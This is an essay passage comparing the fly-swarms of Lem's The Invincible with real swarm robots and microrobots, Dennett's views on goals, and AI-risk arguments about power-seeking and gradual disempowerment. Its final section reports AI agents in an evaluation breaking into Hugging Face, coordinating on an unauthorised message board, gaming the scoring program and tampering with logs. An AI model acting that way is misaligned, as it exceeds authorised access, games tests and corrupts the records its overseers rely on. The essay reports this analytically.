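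The full group formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. With so many robots, even rare faults were certain to occur. A robot with a dead motor could block the robots behind it, and one that had been pushed aside would keep broadcasting its old position, so the error could spread. A Kilobot cannot detect either fault alone, so the program checked whether its distances from its neighbours were changing as they should. If they weren't, the program could restart motors, route other robots around an obstruction, or recalculate a position. The finished shapes were slightly warped and had small gaps, but nobody had to intervene in any run, including 11 with smaller groups.

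The Kilobots come closer than a flock to what the scientists suppose a cloud can do, because together they built a map that none of them could have made alone. They had no leader, but they all carried the same human-written plan of the shape to form, whereas a cloud assembles during a battle without being given a plan.

### Smart dust

Other engineers concentrated on making machines smaller. In the smart dust project, Kristofer Pister and his colleagues aimed to fit a sensor, a power supply, a computer and a communication device into about a cubic millimetre. In a 2001 test in the Californian desert, a small drone dropped six sensors beside a road, and they detected passing vehicles by their magnetism. Those sensors were centimetres across, still much larger than the project's goal.

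The parts did get smaller. In 2003 Pister and three colleagues reported a solar-powered silicon robot that weighed ten milligrams. By 2018 a group at the University of Michigan had a light-powered temperature sensor with a processor in 0.04 cubic millimetres, the volume of a cube about a third of a millimetre across. It used 16 billionths of a watt. Single motes of that size work in the laboratory, but a mote that only measures and reports can't move itself, so smart dust would need wind or people to spread it.

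### Robots smaller than a grain of salt

The Michigan group then worked with roboticists at the University of Pennsylvania. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, a swimming robot 0.34 millimetres long, 0.21 wide and 0.05 thick. It has solar cells, a temperature sensor, a processor and memory, and runs on about 100 nanowatts, or a ten-millionth of a watt. An LED supplies the light in the laboratory, but full sunlight would be bright enough.

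The robot has no moving parts. It passes a current between platinum electrodes, which moves charged particles in the surrounding liquid, and the flow carries the robot along. It typically travels at 3 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre per second, which would be about 35 centimetres in a day, and takes one or two minutes to cover its own length. A full turn takes 20 minutes to an hour.

The robot's memory holds 32 instructions and a few numbers, roughly 500 bits. In one experiment, the robot compared each temperature reading with the previous one. When the water got colder, it swam in an arc, and when the water got warmer, it stopped travelling and turned on the spot. When the team cooled the water around it, it swam away until it reached a warmer place. In the novel, the behaviour of a single fly in the Invincible's laboratory is not much more complex, as the fly moves towards or away from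 a stimulus.

The robots can also report a temperature by swimming in a coded wiggle, which a camera on a microscope can read. Their sensors can detect differences of 0.2 °C. The researchers program the robots with flashes of light, and can address all of them at once or only those of one type. But the robots cannot send messages to one another, and the team normally tested them one at a time.

Penn Engineering's announcement, *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), says the robots can travel "in coordinated groups, much like a school of fish", at up to one body length per second, but both claims are true of a different robot from the same laboratory, which has no computer. *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots* (Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes steering these simpler robots from outside. A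 camera tracked them, and a computer worked out where each should go next and shone a pattern of light on its motors. In one test, the computer steered each robot towards the position of another, and they formed a chain.

So none of these robots both has a computer on board and moves in a group. Robots that do both may come soon. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that newer chips could hold nearly a hundred times as much memory, and that better circuits could make the robots up to ten times faster. Price is unlikely to be an obstacle. The announcement gives a price of a penny each, which is the team's estimate for mass production, and a million robots would then cost $10,000. Even the experimental ones cost less than a dollar each.

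### Flight

A flying robot needs power just to stay up, while a swimming one can rest on the bottom. If the Penn–Michigan swimming robot is as dense as silicon, it weighs about 8 millionths of a gram. It would then have 100 nanowatts, or 12 watts per kilogram, far below the several hundred of a flying honeybee.

Engineers have got around this by leaving out the battery. In 2025 a group at Berkeley flew a robot that weighed 21 milligrams and was less than a centimetre across. It had no power source of its own, and a changing magnetic field from outside equipment made it spin like a propeller. In 2024 a Chinese group flew an aircraft on natural sunlight, but it weighed four grams and was 20 centimetres across. Its solar cells were thin, like the flat sheet in the earlier calculation. Engineers cannot yet build a machine as small as a fly that takes off using only the sunlight it collects.

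Large swarms in the air therefore consist of ordinary battery-powered drones. In October 2025 a company flew 15,947 of them at once over Liuyang in China, a record at the time. A single computer controlled them all, so they only looked like a swarm. Groups without central control are much smaller. Gábor Vásárhelyi, Tamás Vicsek and colleagues in Budapest have had 100 drones criss-cross a circle 250 metres wide, each working out its own route from the movements of the others. These drones are the closest flying equivalent to Reynolds's boids, although people still choose their destinations and charge their batteries.

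### Factories

The Penn–Michigan robots cannot make copies of themselves, so a population of them could only shrink. A commercial foundry makes their chips on silicon wafers. The team at Pennsylvania then thins the chips, adds the electrodes and etches away the silicon between the robots, and usually more than half of the robots work. In von Neumann's terms, the foundry is the constructor and the chip design is the description, and the robot contains neither. The description wouldn't fit in the robot's memory anyway, because the memory needs several transistors to store each bit and so could not hold even one bit about each of the robot's own transistors.

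This rules out evolution among the robots as well as growth in their numbers, because the design changes only when engineers change it.

Machines have copied themselves in a limited sense. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a tower of four ten-centimetre cubes that could assemble a second tower in two and a half minutes, but people had to supply finished cubes, each with its own motor and electronics. RepRap, a 3D printer from the same decade, could print about half its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but someone had to buy the rest and put the printer together. In 2021 an American group reported clumps of frog cells that swept loose cells into new clumps, which then did the same. The clumps stopped reproducing after a few generations, and the loose cells they used were already alive.

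All three copied only the easy part and relied on outside sources for the hard part. Designers of future swarms expect to do the same. In *Swarm Intelligence for Morphogenetic Engineering*, MacLennan and McBride (2019) simulate huge numbers of microscopic robots that build large structures the way an embryo grows. An embryo gets its building material through cell division, which they think may be difficult to imitate, so they suggest bringing in components from outside.

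Repair has got a little further, because a machine made of interchangeable modules can swap a broken one for a spare, though somebody has to make the spares. In 2025, Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, reported bar-shaped modules that crawl together, join into larger machines, and can replace a failed module. A cloud on Regis III replaces its losses in much the same way when new flies fill the holes.

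Machines like these could become a necrosphere only if the factories that make them were part of the population. The factories would have to find their own silicon or iron, run without people, and build more factories as well as more robots. Earth has no factories of this kind, though Lem's planet does if the bushes build the flies.

One real machine smaller than a housefly has all the properties marked "exists" in the table. Engineers have achieved those marked "only separately" only in larger machines or in ones that lack the rest.

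| Property | Best real example | State |
|---|---|---|
| Very small size | Penn–Michigan robot, a third of a millimetre long | Exists |
| Power from light | The same robot, at 100 nanowatts | Exists |
| Computing on board | The same robot, with about 500 bits of memory | Exists |
| Flight | 21-milligram flier driven by an outside magnetic field; four-gram solar aircraft | Only separately |
| Communication between units | Jasmine and Kilobots, about three centimetres across | Only separately |
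| Coordination without a leader | 1,024 Kilobots on a table; 100 drones in the air | Only separately |
| Self-repair | Modules that replace a failed module with a ready-made spare | Only separately |
| Self-copying from raw materials | None; the Cornell tower needed finished cubes | Does not exist |

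## Capability without consciousness or goals

It is harder to rule out a mind in a cloud on Regis III, which may connect the circuits of millions of flies, than in a swimming robot with 500 bits of memory. The expedition's scientists still treat the cloud as mindless, but "mindless" can mean several things. A system has experience if being that system feels like something, as having a toothache does. It understands its situation if it has a working picture of that situation that also helps in unfamiliar cases. It plans if it compares the likely results of several actions before taking one. It has a goal if it represents a result and changes its methods when they no longer lead to that result. A system can have some of these without the others. A chess program looks many moves ahead without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything, while a newborn baby can feel pain but makes no plans.

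### What the crew can observe

The novel never shows events from the cloud's point of view, so the claim that the cloud has no mind comes from the characters and depends on the strength of their evidence.

The ship's scientists have hardly any evidence about whether the machines feel anything. The captured flies did not defend themselves in the laboratory, but those were single flies, and stillness proves little even in a human being. Surgical patients given a muscle relaxant occasionally wake during the operation and feel pain but cannot move. Theories of consciousness do not settle the question either. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and the system need not be alive. If so, a linked cloud might feel something that separate flies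 do not. Researchers who tie feeling to the chemistry of a living body would disagree.

Kukulak sorts the four forms of life in the planet's history into two "animal" ones, the original fauna and the machines, and two "human" ones, the Lyrans and the visitors from Earth. He is comparing their roles in the plot, but an animal can suffer without reasoning. The argument that switching off the flies would hurt nobody therefore depends on the crew's unproven assumption that the flies cannot suffer.

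The cloud could have disabled the Cyclops without understanding how it worked, although its success against a machine it had never encountered might suggest otherwise. A strong magnetic field would ruin a magnetic memory whether or not anything in the cloud understood computers. Similarly, *Penicillium* mould kills bacteria by stopping them from building their cell walls, without knowing anything about cell walls.

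A cloud could have a good memory without understanding anything. After a case of measles, the human immune system keeps cells that recognise the virus for decades and responds faster the next time, without understanding what measles is. The crew never learn how much a cloud remembers, so its memory is weak evidence for or against understanding.

During Rohan's walk, a cloud gathers near him and forms a huge likeness of him, but does not harm him. If a person drew such a likeness, we would naturally conclude that the artist knew what they were looking at.

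Simple feedback could also produce a likeness. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up a sound and play the same wave upside down to cancel it. When somebody talks nearby, the headphones reproduce the speech without understanding a word. The group of flies in the laboratory similarly countered a magnetic field with an opposite one. If a disturbance varies from place to place, each part of a cloud has to match it locally, and the whole cloud then carries an impression of whatever caused it. Rohan's device hid his brain activity, but he was still a warm body that moved and blocked the light. The size of the likeness is not hard to explain, since a man close to a lamp throws a huge shadow. This mechanism is a guess, but it uses only abilities that the scientists have seen in flies or that the cloud needs in a fight.

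The likeness shows that a cloud can register a human shape and leave the man alone. If it had recognised Rohan as one of the creatures that had fired antimatter at it, it would have had good reason to attack. His survival is easier to explain if the cloud attached no meaning to the likeness, though a curious mind might also have spared him. A second likeness formed after he left would have been more revealing, because the cloud would have needed a stored image to make it.

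One of the scientists' own theories weakens their denial. If flies gather in larger numbers for harder problems, forming as large a brain as they need, that brain presumably works something out. The laboratory tests give good grounds for saying that a single fly understands nothing, because a few fixed reactions account for everything it does, but the scientists never tested a cloud and have only assumed that the same is true of it.

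### Dennett's intentional stance

Planning and goals should show in behaviour, so the crew are better placed to judge them than to judge consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics, for example to predict where a stone will fall. An observer taking the design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed, and so expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

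The usual example of the intentional stance is a chess computer. Its opponent cannot trace millions of calculations during a game, but can assume that the computer "wants" to win and will not give away its queen for nothing. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that for Dennett there is no "magic moment" at which a complex system becomes a real agent instead of something that people merely treat as one. The blogger is not convinced, and suggests that it may be more productive to regard the computer as designed to simulate a chess player. This returns to the design stance, which may well describe the program more accurately but is much less help to a player choosing a move.

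It is tempting to take the intentional stance, explaining behavior by beliefs and goals, even where it adds nothing. Johnson-Laird gives an example in *Dennett's Ark*, a review of Dennett's book on the subject. When a paramecium, a single-celled animal, bumps into an obstacle, it backs away and swims off in another direction. The collision lets calcium into the cell, the calcium reverses the beat of the tiny hairs that drive the animal, and it swims forward again once it has pumped the calcium out. This explains the behavior without supposing, as an observer naturally would, that the animal noticed the obstacle and decided on a new course.

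People who write about the flies also describe them as if they had goals or concerns. *'The Invincible' by Stanisław Lem* (2019), a reader's review, describes machines that form powerful swarms "when threatened", and Lem.pl calls them a population "destroying all intelligence". "Threatened" implies that something matters to the flies, and "destroying all intelligence" sounds like an aim, but the flies may simply react to strong fields, some of which come from brains.

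The events of the novel allow a rough comparison between the two descriptions.

| Event | If the cloud wanted to protect the flies | If the cloud only reacted to disturbances | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second starship lands | It might attack early | It would do nothing until something disturbed it | The force dome registers no attack |
| The Cyclops loses its electronic brain, but its gun still works | It would try to put the gun out of action | It would stop when the disturbance stopped | It breaks off the fight |
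| Rohan walks quietly among the flies | It might drive him out or kill him | It would leave him alone | He returns unharmed |

No single event is decisive, because a patient planner could have had reasons to wait. But anyone who believes in the planner has to explain its waiting separately each time, which the simpler description makes unnecessary. Dennett judges a stance by how much it helps with prediction, and by that test there is little reason to credit the cloud with plans.

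### Competence without comprehension

A thing that does not plan can still be very good at what it does. In his *Atlantic* essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension" and credits the idea to Charles Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) quotes a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. In Turing's version, a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

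Turing's point can be checked with binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1. To add one to such a number, a device starts at the right-hand end. If the digit there is 1, the device changes it to 0, moves one place left and repeats. If the digit is 0, or there is no digit, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). A device that follows them always gets the right answer, although it contains only rules about marks and moves and nothing about numbers.

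The Invincible runs this way when the novel opens. Eighty-three men are asleep, and only automata are at work on the bridge. They shut off the engine when the sun ahead fills half the width of their screen. They can do this without knowing what a sun is or why anyone would want to visit one. Engineers who did understand suns designed these automata, whereas selection took over from the engineers long ago in shaping the flies on Regis III, if Lauda is right.

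### Goals that nobody has

Selection can produce behaviour that has a reason without producing anyone who knows the reason. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind and naked, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It then gets all the food its foster parents bring, but it doesn't know this is the benefit of pushing them out. Cuckoos whose chicks behaved this way left more descendants. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating", and his *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) discusses how evolution relates to explanation by purposes. The cuckoo chick has an as-if goal, meaning that it reliably brings about a result it does not represent.

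Selection can even set the strength of a reaction as though somebody had weighed the costs. Suppose that forming a cloud costs the flies C, in lost sunlight and damaged members, and that failing to form one against a real danger costs them L. If a certain kind of disturbance is dangerous with probability p, a reaction pays on average when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

With C = 1 and L = 100, the flies do best if they react to anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. At that threshold, ninety-nine out of a hundred alarms are false. The physician Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people also put up with a detector that goes off for burnt toast. No fly has to calculate the threshold, because flies that reacted too rarely or too often would have left fewer copies. The attack on Regnar's party may have been a false alarm of this kind. If so, the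 men had not threatened anything when they were killed.

The argument has a gap because it treats the flies as one body with a common interest. Hayles writes that a single fly has no value in itself and that only the swarm has survival value, but selection does not automatically favour what is good for a group. A fly that stays on its rock while the others fight runs no risk and gets the same protection. If it builds its own copies and they inherit the habit, flies that stay behind will spread until too few of the others are left to form a cloud.

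The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a solution in 1964, the year of Lem's book. A costly act that helps others can spread if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the one that acts, b is the benefit to the others, and r measures how much more likely they are than the average member of the population to have inherited the same behaviour. If a fly's copies settle around it, r is high and defence can evolve. If the wind scatters them, r is close to zero. The difficulty would be much smaller if the bushes built the flies, because a stay-at-home fly would then have no copies of its own, and a bush that built good defenders would protect itself.

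A change in circumstances can reveal that a goal is only apparent. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. They reach the water so reliably that they seem to be aiming for it. On a beach with street lamps behind it, many crawl inland and die. An animal that represented the sea as its destination could notice that it was getting no closer and turn round.

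Dennett would resist drawing a sharp line between as-if goals and real ones, and he has a point, since turtles, dogs and people differ by degrees in how many obstacles they can get around. The philosopher John Searle thought the difference was one of kind, and used "as-if" for cases where people only talk as though a thing had a mind. The crew can predict how the cloud will behave when they try something new without settling this question, but they need to know how flexible the cloud is.

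### Does the difference matter to the victims?

One could reasonably say that a cloud defends itself, and therefore has a goal in every sense that matters to the people it kills, since the lack of any intent to kill did not help the crew of the Condor.

The surviving crew's options depend on what they are facing. They cannot bargain with the cloud or deter it, which makes it worse than a human enemy. In other ways it is easier to deal with, because it will not pretend to retreat, lie about its strength or save its best weapon for later. It also does not pursue the ship, as an enemy with a grudge might.

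Deception is a less clear case, because Rohan's device does fool the flies, though only as burnt toast fools a smoke detector. A human guard who found out about the device would start looking for other signs of an intruder, such as footprints. The flies cannot become suspicious, so the trick should keep working until selection changes them.

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre found a similar weakness in a digger wasp. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to look around. Fabre moved the cricket a short way off some forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Wasps from another colony stopped after two or three rounds and pulled the cricket straight in. Even a simple animal can be more flexible than the first test suggests, and the crew have made very few tests of a cloud.

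The swarm's lack of foresight would also matter in a larger attack. Kukulak mentions a proposal by Sarner, a member of the expedition, to set off thermonuclear charges in the oceans and kill the rooted machines by depriving them of sunlight. An enemy that could plan would try to stop the bombs from reaching the sea. The flies would probably not react until the light began to fade, too late to prevent the attack, though they might still survive in enormous numbers.

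This answer would fail for a more flexible machine. If a cloud could find its way around every new obstacle, it would be pointless to tell the crew that the cloud's goal was only "as-if".

### Sterling's "Swarm" and Watts's *Blindsight*

Two later writers also doubted that minds help their owners survive, but each imagined creatures lacking a different part of the mind. In Bruce Sterling's story "Swarm" (1982), two human scientists study a colony of insect-like aliens inside an asteroid. The colony has specialised castes and no apparent intelligence. One of the scientists, Simon Afriel, secretly wants to learn how to control it with its own chemical signals and breed it as a workforce. His experiments trigger an instinctive reaction in which the queen lays an egg that develops into a new caste. This caste is highly intelligent, has memories inherited from many species, and explains to Afriel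 what has happened.

The colony produces intelligence only when it needs it, which resembles the theory that the flies form as large a brain as a problem requires. But the new caste talks, threatens and plans, so Afriel faces an opponent that has goals and can state them. It tells him that fifteen other intelligent species have invaded the colony and become parts of it, and that intelligent races last only a few thousand years before they fall silent. Its evidence is weaker than its conclusion, because it admits that it cannot tell whether the vanished races died out or developed into something beyond its understanding. The colony also had to become intelligent to deal with Afriel, which suggests that intelligence is useful at least in emergencies.

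In Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), a human crew meets aliens called scramblers, which are cleverer than the humans but have no consciousness. The alien vessel talks to the crew in fluent English, and their linguist concludes that it does not understand what it is saying. One scrambler escapes notice by moving only while the observer's eyes are jumping from one point to another. The novel presents self-awareness as slow and resource-intensive, and suggests that intelligence might work better without it.

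Watts took his title from blindsight, a real condition. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient with damage to the primary visual cortex. He said he saw nothing in part of his field of view, but when asked to guess, he could point to lights there with surprising accuracy. In 2008 another group described a man, blind after two strokes, who walked along a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything. These cases partly support Watts because they show skilled behaviour without reported experience. But people with blindsight see much less well than other people, they seldom use the ability unless prompted, and some researchers suspect that they have faint visual experiences.

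The scramblers would be far more dangerous than the flies because they can study a new opponent and exploit its weaknesses. A cloud has only the reactions its flies inherited and whatever their joined circuits can add. *Blindsight* is about the absence of experience, which makes no difference to how a fight goes. The absence of planning and goals matters more in *The Invincible*, and it gives Rohan his chance.

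### Which arguments about AI need goals?

The best-known argument for AI catastrophe concerns systems that plan. Staying switched on and gaining money or computing power would help with almost any goal, so a capable planner might resist human control without hating anybody. The argument assumes that a system has goals, or behaves as if it did, flexibly enough for the same reasoning to apply. It does not assume that the system has experiences, so the objection that computers are not conscious does not answer it. Hendrycks's argument about selection assumes less, because systems could spread at people's expense without representing that as an aim.

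*The Invincible* illustrates that great harm can occur without any human or machine intending it. The story cannot show how likely this is, because Lem chose the energy source, the weapon and the winner, and could have made the clever robots win instead. Estimating the probability requires looking at real systems and the conditions in which people use them.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise without a sudden takeover or "overtly hostile AI systems". They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these tasks, they have less reason to serve people. For example, a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending has a strong reason to keep them healthy and employed. If that revenue came from companies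 run by AI instead, the government could neglect most of its citizens without losing much money, and citizens without money would find it harder to change its policies.

People can lose control of AI gradually through steps that are each sensible for whoever takes them. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry buys the system that makes fewer mistakes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved. In one pathway it describes, widespread use of AI leaves people without jobs and unable to afford basic necessities. Like Lem's cloud, this process has no single commander to remove, so much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's needs.

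The resemblance to Regis III is limited. The AI systems in this argument may understand and plan very well, each for its own user, though the argument does not require them to want power over people. People also build these systems, pay for them and benefit from them for a long time, whereas nobody on Regis III ever needed the flies. In this respect, the argument is closer to Butler's *Erewhon* than to Lem.

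*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a serious weakness if that loss of influence would itself interrupt progress. People who have lost their incomes stop buying things, and they may strike, riot or vote for a ban while they still can. Data centres need reliable electricity and a supply of chips, and disorder could interrupt either. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that AI replaces human workers and customers faster than people react. The flies did not face this problem because they ran on sunlight, which does not depend on a functioning society.

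### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 looks more like an attack by the cloud, but it involved considerable reasoning. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that can work by themselves for long periods and run their own code, could exploit software flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

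About 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes, or closed computing environments, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

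Flies may influence one another through their fields, but nothing suggests that they communicate information. The agents sent messages that other agents could read and disagree with. A reader's comment on the copy of the report posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that refused to take part. The agent inferred that another agent had probably uploaded harmful data to gain access to hidden material, and called this malicious. This one refusal is enough to show a kind of behaviour that no fly displays, although the other agents that stayed out did not necessarily refuse, since some may never have seen an invitation.

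An agent's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what drives it, and none of this shows that the agents felt anything. A LessWrong comment also objects to the restrictive terms of the access OpenAI gave the investigators. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report said so. Even so, it would be hard to explain days of joint work on a scoring program without assuming the agents had plans.

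The purpose of the plans is harder to determine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. METR has asked companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and working conditions produced them. Locking away the solutions would stop agents that wanted to steal them, but agents that wanted to understand the scoring program would keep looking for another way in.
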